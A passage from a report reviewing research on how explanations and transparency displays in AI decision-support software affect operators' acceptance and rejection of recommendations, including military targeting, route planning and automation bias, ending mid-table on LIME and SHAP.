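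*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They said AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene.

This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The notice mentions both decision support systems and autonomous targeting tools. The hearing's five witnesses included staff from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Their warning is expert opinion. Measurements of how many seconds operators spend on each recommendation, and how many bad ones they reject in that time, would be more useful.

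Human Rights Watch, one of the organisations that sent a witness, had already made the legal argument in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take required precautions. On this view, commanders partly choose how much time is available for a check. They have less choice on the supply run, where the deadline depends on the patients' condition, although the army still chooses how many missions each operator handles at once.

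IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that software can also narrow the choice before the operator sees it, and that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. An operator who sees only Robots A and B may never think of the truck and driver. Looking for other options takes time, and a busy operator will probably drop that step first.

Probasco and colleagues warn that armed forces may expect software to let them make faster decisions with fewer people. They cite reporting on Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to those reports, people supervised the software extensively before October 2023 but stopped reviewing each result after a policy change. The reported change was in how the organisation used the system, so a better on-screen explanation would not have prevented it.

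Commanders can work out in advance how much time operators will have for each check. An operator who needs 30 seconds per recommendation can handle at most 120 an hour. If the software produces 200 an hour, the operator has an average of 18 seconds for each. The commander can add operators, slow the software down, or decide beforehand which low-risk recommendations need no individual check. Probasco and colleagues also recommend qualifying operators, certifying units repeatedly, and keeping records of how the system is used and how well it works, which would show whether operators are getting the 30 seconds they need.

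## What experiments with vehicle operators found

Spending thirty seconds on an explanation is useful only if it helps the operator reject more wrong recommendations without also rejecting more right ones. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers in Sweden, the United States and Australia tested displays on people who judged recommended vehicles, routes or targets in simulated missions. In one experiment, a single line of reasoning nearly doubled the share of wrong routes that people rejected. In others, giving reasons did not help people catch more wrong recommendations.

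### Three levels of transparency

Most of these experiments used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. An "agent" here is software that recommends or carries out plans. Situation awareness is a psychologist's term for noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The model applies the same division to what a screen shows about the software:

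| Level | What the screen shows | In the supply run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's current state, goals and proposed action | Send Robot A by the valley road |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Shortest mean travel time, 32 minutes against 35 |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and the uncertainty | 89% chance of delivery within 40 minutes, but few past runs in rain |

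The levels are separate, so a screen for a hurried operator can leave out level 2.

Chen and colleagues classify each decision by whether the software was right and what the operator did. An operator can accept a right recommendation, reject a right one, accept a wrong one, reject a wrong one and choose correctly, or reject a wrong one and choose another wrong option. An operator would do the last of these by rejecting Robot A because of a mine on the valley road, then sending a truck down the same road.

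### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, much as an Allied IMPACT operator does. For each mission, the software offered a top plan and a second plan. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. One display showed level 1 alone, another showed levels 1 and 2, and the third showed all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the top plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

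Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose as the display showed more information, while workload and response time did not. These results were better than those in Helldin's 2014 Swedish thesis on classifying targets, which found that showing the software's reasoning improved performance but made people slower and increased their workload.

The design made rejection easier than it usually is. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, points out that participants could not change a plan or reject both. Anyone who rightly doubted the top plan already had the better one on the screen. Always choosing the top plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

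Stowers and colleagues followed this up in 2017 with a new interface that separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3. By Chan's account, participants made more correct decisions when the display included uncertainty and did not report a higher workload, but they took longer than with levels 1 and 2 alone. They trusted the software's handling of information most when it showed uncertainty, but they trusted its decisions most, and found it most usable, when it showed predictions without uncertainty.

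Other reports from this line of research had similar results. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further. In an interface evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, although performance improved. A designer who chose the display users liked best might therefore remove information that helps them. The two plan-choice experiments expressed uncertainty in text or graphics, and Chan suggests that numbers might affect trust and usability differently.

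### More acceptance, but no more rejection

Chan tested the three levels on a different task, with 27 staff from Australia's defence science agency. They had to identify ships as friendly, neutral or suspect, and the software recommended an answer based on an uncrewed aircraft's sensors. Each participant used all three displays, in varying order, and judged 20 ships with each. The software was wrong about six of every 20 because it lacked information from the participant's own ship, such as its radar.

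| | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Correct rejection | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Time for a correct acceptance | 25 seconds | 24 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Time for a correct rejection | 26 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |

Correct acceptance rose with each added level. The differences in correct rejection were small enough to be chance, but each display had only six wrong recommendations. Each average therefore has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Overall workload did not change significantly. Trust in the software's analysis rose from 4.8 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but trust in its decisions did not change reliably.

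A common summary statistic hides this pattern. Let H be the share of right recommendations that people accept and F the share of wrong ones they accept. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, defines sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Higher values mean that people are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. In Chan's experiment d′ rose from 1.99 with level 1 to 2.66 with all three levels, which looks like a clear success. But F hardly changed, so the improvement came from accepting more of the right recommendations. A second measure, response bias, showed that people had also become readier to accept whatever the software recommended. A buyer who saw only d′ would not know that operators were still approving about as many wrong recommendations as before.

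Chan suggests that people may want a stronger argument before they reject a recommendation that comes with reasons. The source of the errors may also matter. The software lacked the ship's radar data, so it could list only the evidence it had, and participants had to find the contrary evidence elsewhere on the screen. This could explain why they took seven seconds longer to reject a wrong answer. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the errors also came from outside information, yet Chan reports that rejection improved there. Having a second plan to compare may have helped.

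### A short reason, then too much detail

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that help separate the effect of giving operators a reason from the effect of giving them more information. In the first, 60 people from the University of Central Florida and the local community, with an average age of 21, guided a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles. Each person did three half-hour missions, with six suggested route changes per mission. A third of the suggestions were wrong. During the missions, participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from command.

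One group of 20 saw only the software's suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago the software had received the report. Everyone could see the hazard on a map, and command sent messages confirming it or saying it had cleared. All three groups therefore had enough information to decide correctly without the software.

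The second experiment used 60 new participants and a map that showed hazards on both the current route and the proposed one. The reasons were also longer and listed every hazard with the weight the software gave it (high, medium or low). The percentages below are based on the average number of mistakes per person.

| | Correct rejection | Correct acceptance | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
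| **Hazards shown on current route only** | | | |
| Suggestion alone | 46% | 93% | 7.6 seconds |
| With reason | 81% | 91% | 7.5 seconds |
| With reason and report's age | 56% | 94% | 8.1 seconds |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Suggestion alone | 83% | 69% | 10.9 seconds |
| With reasons | 85% | 68% | 12.5 seconds |
| With reasons and reports' ages | 75% | 74% | 12.5 seconds |

In the first experiment, the short reason raised correct rejection from 46% to 81%, with little effect on correct acceptance or speed. Adding the report's age lowered correct rejection to 56%. Wright and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong suggestions complacency. They think the age made the message ambiguous because they had not told participants how to use it. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army overview, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) conclude that short explanations reduce misuse of automation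 and that superfluous information hurts performance.

Calling the age of a report "superfluous" goes too far, because the age can reveal that the planner has missed recent news. But it helps only if the operator has something to compare it with. If command has since announced that the hazard has cleared, "Received 1 hour ago" might even make the outdated report seem current. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by showing the times of the report and the announcement together.

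Trust scores in the first experiment were a poor guide to choosing a display. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 59 in the group shown only the suggestion, 54 in the group also shown the reason, and 62 in the group shown the reason and the report's age. The group with the lowest trust rejected the most wrong suggestions, although the difference in trust between it and the suggestion-only group could be due to chance. Overall workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups in either experiment.

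Wright and colleagues also treat quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but their data make this hard to accept. In the first experiment, people who saw the short reason made the fewest wrong acceptances and made them fastest, in about 6 seconds against 8 for the other groups. A quick decision may mean that someone hasn't checked, or that the display has made checking easy.

### The reason or the information?

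More information about the roads also helped people reject wrong suggestions. Among people who saw no reasons for the suggestions, those whose map showed hazards on one route rejected 46% of the wrong ones, while those whose map showed hazards on both routes rejected 83%. But people with the fuller map also rejected 31% of the right suggestions, compared with 7% for those with the simpler map. They averaged 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 with the simpler map, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra information seems to have made people more willing to overrule the software without making them better at judging when to do so. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because Wright and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

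With the short reason, by contrast, people rejected far more wrong suggestions and hardly any more right ones, even though the reason only named a hazard already on the map. Their average score was 15.7 out of 18. The reason probably helped by showing which hazard the software was relying on, so people could check it against command's messages. It may also have helped just by repeating the hazard next to the suggestion. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same words as an ordinary road notice rather than as the software's reason.

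Once the map showed hazards on both routes, the reasons made no reliable difference to either kind of decision. People who saw the longest messages, which included the reports' ages, also spotted fewer threats in the camera feeds. Longer explanations may leave operators with less attention for the rest of the mission.

### When people can change the plan

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, let people revise a recommendation instead of just accepting or refusing it. They recruited 247 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a civilian task meant to resemble military route planning, in which participants assigned delivery trucks to regions to maximize revenue. Participants worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different software tool. One plan was the best possible, and the others were worth 80%, 60% and 40% as much.

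People performed best with the perfect tool and significantly worse with each of the others. They also trusted the 40% tool less than the perfect one. Frame and colleagues conclude that distrust did not protect people from bad advice, perhaps because they stayed too close to the plan they were given, an effect called anchoring.

The experiment does not establish that people anchored on the tool's plan. Anyone who approved the perfect plan got a perfect score, so performance would probably fall with a worse tool even without anchoring. The experiment also had no group that planned without a tool, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The tool's accuracy was only weakly linked to people's own accuracy, explaining no more than about 4% of the variation in scores on the first two maps, and the last two maps showed no reliable link.

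At the start, each person saw either no explanation or one of three: a written description, a flowchart, or example solutions with notes. These described how the software worked in general, not why it had chosen a particular route. When participants later ranked the three, 40% put the written description first, 32% the flowchart and 28% the examples. They rated the flowchart hardest to understand. The rankings measure only preference, and Frame and colleagues do not report whether people who saw an explanation made better plans than those who saw none.

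People who said they knew more about algorithms or route planning trusted the tools more and performed worse. This is a reason not to assume that experienced operators need less help, but online workers' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for tests of military skill.

### How far the results apply

None of these experiments put a trained crew in charge of real vehicles. Chan's participants worked at a defence science agency, and most of those in Wright and colleagues' study were young adults at a university. Soldiers might make better use of an hour-old bomb report because they know how quickly such reports go out of date. They might also be more likely to follow a recommendation that seems to come from command.

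The simulated tasks also left out some of the consequences of a real decision. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, the simulation paused once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, so thinking about it did not delay the convoy. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original. Accepting an unnecessary detour must therefore have looked fairly harmless, and some of what the researchers counted as complacency may have been a reasonable choice by unsure participants.

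Wright and colleagues had 20 people in each group, which was enough to detect the large effect of the short reason, but they might have missed smaller effects. None of their groups would meet the 80% standard in the model requirement for the delivery software. The group that saw the short reason rejected 81% of wrong suggestions, but its 95% interval extends below 80%, from about 71% to 91%. In the second experiment, the best group rejected 85%, with an interval from 78% to 92%, and accepted only 68% of the right suggestions.

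The software was also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate in service. Chan chose an error rate of 30% partly because Wickens and Dixon had found in 2007 that people whose automation was less than 70% reliable did worse than people with none. Wright and colleagues' software was right 66% of the time and Mercado and colleagues' 62.5%, both below that threshold. Neither experiment included a group that worked unaided, so neither can show that any version of the display was better than switching the software off.

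A lower error rate can change which display looks best. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that people accept and reject them at the rates in Wright and colleagues' experiments:

| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 27 | 67 |
| With reason | 10 | 87 |
| With reason and report's age | 22 | 59 |
| Suggestion alone, hazards shown on both routes | 8 | 297 |

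With the short reason, people accept about 17 fewer wrong recommendations but refuse about 20 more good ones, so the total number of mistakes hardly changes. The reason is still worth giving if approving a bad route is much worse than refusing a good one, as it would be if the bad route were mined. With the fuller map, people refuse only one or two more wrong recommendations than they do with the short reason, but they also refuse about 210 more good ones.

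The real figures would probably differ, because people would probably check less carefully if only one recommendation in 20 were wrong. The small differences in refusals between the first three rows could also be chance. Even so, a display that performs well when a third of the recommendations are wrong could cause too many needless refusals in service.

### How much to show

The best-supported choice is a short reason that names the fact the recommendation depends on, placed where the operator can compare it with the latest report. For the supply run, the screen might say:

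> The algorithm chose Robot A and the valley road because this option had the shortest average time, 32 minutes. The 40-minute limit did not affect this choice. Robot A has an 89% chance of delivering within 40 minutes, and Robot B has a 92% chance. The algorithm used yesterday's 16:00 road report and did not use a newer report, from 10 minutes ago, of a fallen tree.

The last two sentences make the report's age useful because they show the operator that the planner has missed something. If there is no newer report, the screen could show a rule the operator learned in training, such as "check with the patrol if the report is more than six hours old". The main screen should leave out the age if there is neither a newer report nor a rule to show beside it.

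The display should show the chances of success even if users find it less pleasant to use with uncertainty included. Stowers and colleagues' participants made better decisions when they could see the uncertainty, and the extra seconds matter little on a 40-minute run, though they matter more to an operator who handles a recommendation every 30 seconds. When Chan's participants could see the software's reasoning, they took 33 seconds on average to reject a wrong answer, which is longer than that operator has.

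A display can hide the full list of hazards and their weights until the operator presses a button, since the list made no reliable difference when Wright and colleagues' participants could already see the hazards on the map. Barnes and colleagues recommend fitting displays and training to each person's abilities and experience. In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, people with weaker working memory accepted more wrong suggestions. That is a reason to let operators open the details when they want them, but it doesn't show which operators should see more by default.

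In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, showing operators the report's age lowered the rate of correct rejections from 81% to 56%, while decision times hardly changed and trust rose. Designers should add one piece of information at a time and count wrong acceptances and needless refusals separately.

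## Why people accept wrong recommendations that come with explanations

Most of the experiments with vehicle operators had only a few dozen participants, but researchers have tested explanations on far more people in everyday tasks, such as judging incomes or house prices. On average, adding an explanation to a recommendation improved people's decisions only slightly. In some experiments, it led them to accept more wrong recommendations, a tendency researchers call automation bias or overreliance.

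### What the explanation adds

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to judge 50 real cases each. Half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years, and the other half judged whether people had a high income. Within each half, a third worked alone, a third saw a program's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule listing the facts that had determined it. The program was right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

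The software's predictions helped people judge incomes but not reoffending, and adding explanations made no reliable difference to either. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations did not help them tell the two apart. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 186 would have done at least as well by copying the software, and only four of the 14 who outscored it had explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw predictions alone, they could have wrongly credited the improvement on incomes to the explanations.

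Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of tasks with right or wrong answers. People did 0.09 standard deviations better with a prediction and an explanation than with a prediction alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, where scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, that gain would mean about one more correct answer in 100. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05, which could be chance, in those with the lowest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found no benefit from listing the important facts, showing similar examples, or doing both.

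The operator's approval should also catch mistakes that the software would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations did not significantly change this. On tasks where people were better than the software, however, the two together did better than either alone. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the software with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software. If so, an operator is most useful on missions where they know something the planner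 does not.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that few included feedback on whether each decision had been right. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the software together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so another difference between them could explain the result. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still did not help.

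### Surveys of soldiers and the public

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so the study does not prove that a little knowledge causes overreliance. But it is a reason to be wary of a short course that makes operators familiar with the software without showing them its mistakes.

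*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, although according to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. Training may be the reason for the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways, and they are not yet officers.

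Serving personnel may instead reject recommendations they should accept. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They showed strong algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Reduced aversion is an improvement only if people accept more right recommendations without also accepting more wrong ones. People also have good reason to demand more evidence when a decision might kill civilians than when they are sending medical supplies.

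How often people accept wrong recommendations from software varies widely between studies. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) gives a rate of 60% to 80%. In a house-price experiment in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants who saw recommendations accepted 74% of the wrong ones. But Chan's participants, who were identifying ships, accepted only about 20%.

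### An explanation as a sign of competence

An explanation, whatever its content, can make software look competent. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) cites research in which people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, it also mattered whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. A neatly worded reason could give the same impression without any such description.

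Le and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people tend to accept more recommendations, right or wrong, when these come with explanations. But Alufaisan and colleagues' participants followed the software equally often with and without explanations. In the supply run, the danger is that "32 minutes against 35" sounds precise, so the operator may assume that the software has also accounted for the deadline.

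### The cost of checking

Even an operator who doubts a recommendation may decide that checking it is not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. By the same reasoning as for asking a question during a mission, a check is worthwhile when

e × f × L > k

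where e is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, f the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and k the cost of checking.

Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and accepting a bad route is as bad as losing 30 minutes of the operator's time. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than 72 seconds (0.05 × 0.8 × 30 minutes). Now suppose a convincing explanation persuades the operator that only one recommendation in 100 is wrong. The operator will then think a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 14 seconds, and will skip a 30-second check that should have been made. An explanation can therefore increase overreliance by making errors seem rarer, or reduce it by making them quicker to find.

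To test the idea, the researchers had people look for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help, and varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer and how much people gained by checking. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. This is good evidence that overreliance depends partly on the task and the display, and that designers can reduce it.

### Anchoring on the first answer

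A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from software that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To measure the evidence people required, the researchers used

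c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and z works as in the formula for d′. A lower c means that people needed less evidence to say yes.

Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, the largest shift in any group. People who saw evidence without a recommendation did not differ reliably from those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not prevent the shift.

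Needing less evidence can sometimes be an improvement. In the study's statistical model, people without help had a c of 1.16, so they rejected many real themes. If their ability to tell real themes from false ones was average for such tasks (for example, a d′ of 1), lowering c by 0.34 would raise acceptance of real themes from about 25% to 37%, and of false ones from about 5% to 9%. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It might be better when choosing a supply route, but few commanders would want nearly twice as many false targets.

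*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found signs that people with AI also think less about the facts. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four strangers had an above-average income, using 20 facts such as age and education. When they described how they had decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 of these facts on average, those given a recommendation mentioned 2.0, and those shown only the AI's evidence, with no recommendation, mentioned about 1.6. This last group seems to have left some of the thinking to the AI even though it did not give them an answer.

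### Explanations that nobody opens

One group in Kornowicz's experiment had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Only 63% opened it in every round, although there were four rounds and accurate answers earned a bonus. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, suggest that people may avoid explanations because they think the software is usually right, believe they already understand it, or prefer not to read about risks. The paper presents no new data, but the first reason is especially likely to apply to an operator whose last 50 deliveries went well.

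A good reason to show the main facts automatically, as the model requirement for the delivery software specifies, is that the operators who most need the explanation may be the least likely to ask for it.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help only when they let people verify the software's answer. If software predicts that a defendant will reoffend, knowing which facts led to the prediction does not let people check whether it is correct. But anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it crosses a wall.

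The argument fits much of the evidence. Alufaisan and colleagues' rules were of the first kind and did not help. People could check Wright and colleagues' short reason against command's messages and Sukkerd and colleagues' trade-offs against a price list, and both explanations helped. Chan's participants had to look elsewhere for contrary evidence, and the explanations did not help them reject wrong answers. The argument could also explain why Haag found no difference between types of explanation, since the same type may be easy to check in one task and impossible in another.

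However, it is easy to call an explanation verifiable after seeing that it worked. A fairer test would be to first measure how much time each explanation saves someone checking an answer, then see whether the explanations that save the most time also prevent the most mistakes.

People also need some knowledge of their own to spot a flaw. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) makes this point about explanations in general, and two cases from Le and colleagues' study illustrate it. In one, a participant overruled the software, thinking it had overlooked that a house was very old. In the other, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the price was high. Participants could read the evidence easily but had no independent information to check it against.

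"Only" is also too strong. In the supply run, the operator can call the patrol to verify that yesterday's road report is out of date, but nobody can verify Robot A's 89% chance of success before it leaves. The operator has to judge that figure by how often similar estimates have been right. If Berger and colleagues are correct about feedback, seeing past results can teach people when to trust the software even if they cannot check today's answer.

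### Deciding first

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. Miller reports that Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other methods, a forced wait and showing the recommendation only on request. These methods slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stick to their own mistakes. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

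Having operators decide before they see the recommendation adds a whole extra decision to each task. Kornowicz's participants took 41 seconds to judge an income without help. In the simulated Allied IMPACT trials, experts worked through 35 tasks an hour. If each task needed one approval and an extra 41 seconds, the operator would spend 24 minutes of every hour on first decisions, and planning a route by hand would probably take much longer than judging an income. This suits someone running a dozen vehicles only for a few high-risk choices. A quicker version would have the operator enter the deadline and name the main danger before the recommendation appears. That might be enough to expose a planner that ignores the deadline, but researchers would need to test it.

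### Forced pauses

A pause gives people time to think but doesn't require them to. Le and colleagues describe a version that hides the recommendation for 30 seconds. At 35 approvals an hour, that adds up to 17.5 minutes of waiting. A busy operator would presumably spend that time on another vehicle instead of thinking about the decision.

In the supply run, a 30-second delay also lowers either robot's chance of success by more than one percentage point. The pause would have to prevent enough bad choices to make up for this, which is doubtful given the slight effect in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments. Pauses are better suited to decisions with no close deadline, such as what to do about the building in the Australian scenario.

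### Training with known errors

Training takes time before the mission instead of during it, so it best suits an operator with many vehicles. In a simulator, instructors can insert errors such as an old map or a missing deadline, let the operator decide, and then reveal the result.

The simulator can also show what would have happened whether the operator accepted or refused a recommendation. On a real mission, an operator who refuses Robot A never finds out whether it would have arrived on time. Operators learn when they were wrong to accept a recommendation but not when they were wrong to refuse one, so experience alone could make them too cautious.

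The evidence for training is promising but indirect. Berger and colleagues' figures, +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, come from different studies, and the West Point result comes from comparing different groups of people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose cases include US Army and Navy air defence incidents, recommends training alongside changes to design and procedures. Benk and Miller's results suggest that training may not be enough, because knowledge of the task made people more accurate, but recommendations still lowered the amount of evidence they required.

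An army could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by giving all operators the same practice missions, telling a random half how each recommendation turned out, and then comparing how many errors of other kinds the two groups catch.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders also record their reasoning and that colleagues be assigned to challenge it. They give no measurements. Both practices would take too long for routine deliveries but could suit a plan that a headquarters has hours to prepare.

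### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes that decision-support software stop recommending options, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He compares two friends: Bluster, who always announces the right answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision support is like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation usually defends the software's choice, whereas Miller wants people to be able to examine the strengths and weaknesses of any option.

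For the supply run, such a screen would show the points for and against each robot side by side, without recommending one. An operator could still choose the wrong robot, but would see that the fastest one is not the most likely to meet the deadline.

Three experiments have compared versions of this idea with ordinary recommendations:

| Experiment | Effect of showing evidence instead of a recommendation | Time |
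|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 302 people, house prices | Agreement with wrong predictions fell from 74% to 53%, but disagreement with right ones rose from 18% to 24% | No significant difference |
| Kornowicz, 375 people, incomes | No significant difference in accuracy | 52 seconds, up from 41 |
| Benk and Miller, 290 people, word puzzles | No significant difference in accuracy; people required about as much evidence as those without AI | 48.5 seconds, up from 28.9 |

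Le and colleagues' result is the most encouraging, and their participants' probability estimates also became more accurate. But the software was wrong on half the questions, which favours any method that makes people disagree with it. If only 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the rates stayed the same, people would go along with about 10 fewer wrong ones and reject about 63 more right ones. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad route were more than about six times as harmful as refusing a good one. Miller also helped write both studies that favour the proposal, while Kornowicz, who tested it independently, found no benefit. (Kornowicz's version made people press a button to see the evidence, which may have weakened it.)

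The extra 20 seconds or so per decision in Benk and Miller's experiment would take up more than 11 minutes of an hour with 35 approvals. Miller recommends the method for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. An operator with many vehicles should therefore keep getting recommendations, with the next-best option beside them, for routine deliveries, and get evidence alone for the rare decisions that could lead to deaths.

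In the building search, the system could list the toys as evidence for children, and the gunfire and adult-sized figures as evidence for fighters, instead of just reporting that the occupants are probably children. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who did best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Command could do the same by asking what the robot would be likely to find if fighters had taken over a family's home. That would include toys, so finding them doesn't rule out fighters.

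## The difference between having an explanation and understanding

Training, forced pauses and lists of evidence help only if the explanation on the screen matches what the software did and the operator draws the right conclusions from it. Either condition can fail on its own. An operator who carefully studies an inaccurate explanation will only become more confident in a false account of the calculation. When an operator misreads an accurate explanation, engineers won't find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the software's log.

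### Reasons that did not produce the recommendation

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the output. In the supply run, "Robot A is less likely to break down" is true but unfaithful as a reason for the ranking, because the ranking uses only average travel times. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful without containing a false figure, which makes the fault hard to spot on the screen.

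It is easy to explain a calculation faithfully when it is simple enough to display. When a neural network makes the choice, engineers often fit a simpler model to its outputs afterwards and explain that model instead. Suppose they fit the rule "take the valley road unless it is closed" to a delivery planner, and the rule matches the planner's choice on 190 of 200 past runs. On the other ten, the valley road was open but partly flooded, so the planner chose the ridge track. The engineers could truthfully claim 95% agreement, but the rule leaves out the travel times the planner was comparing, and it fails on the unusual days when an operator most needs help.

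In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) quotes a paper from DARPA's explainable AI programme that calls it "fundamentally unethical" to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. By that standard, the 95% figure should come with a list of the conditions in which the rule fails.

An explanation can also fit several answers equally well. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier highlights the parts of a dog photograph that count as evidence for each possible label. The highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are very similar. The highlighting does not show why the classifier chose one label over the other, but an operator who saw only the husky version might think the classifier had sensibly relied on the dog's face.

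### When two methods disagree

LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, show how much each input contributed to a prediction, usually as a bar chart. Dorsch and Moll (2024) explain in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* that LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around the case in question, and that SHAP calculates each input's average contribution across all combinations of the other inputs.

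The two can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a learned model predicts that Robot A will take 44 minutes today, compared with 32 on a dry road with a light load:

| Input | Contribution compared with a dry road and light load | Effect of a small change today |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 9 minutes | None, because the ground is already saturated |
| Load | 3 minutes | 1 minute for every 10 kilograms |

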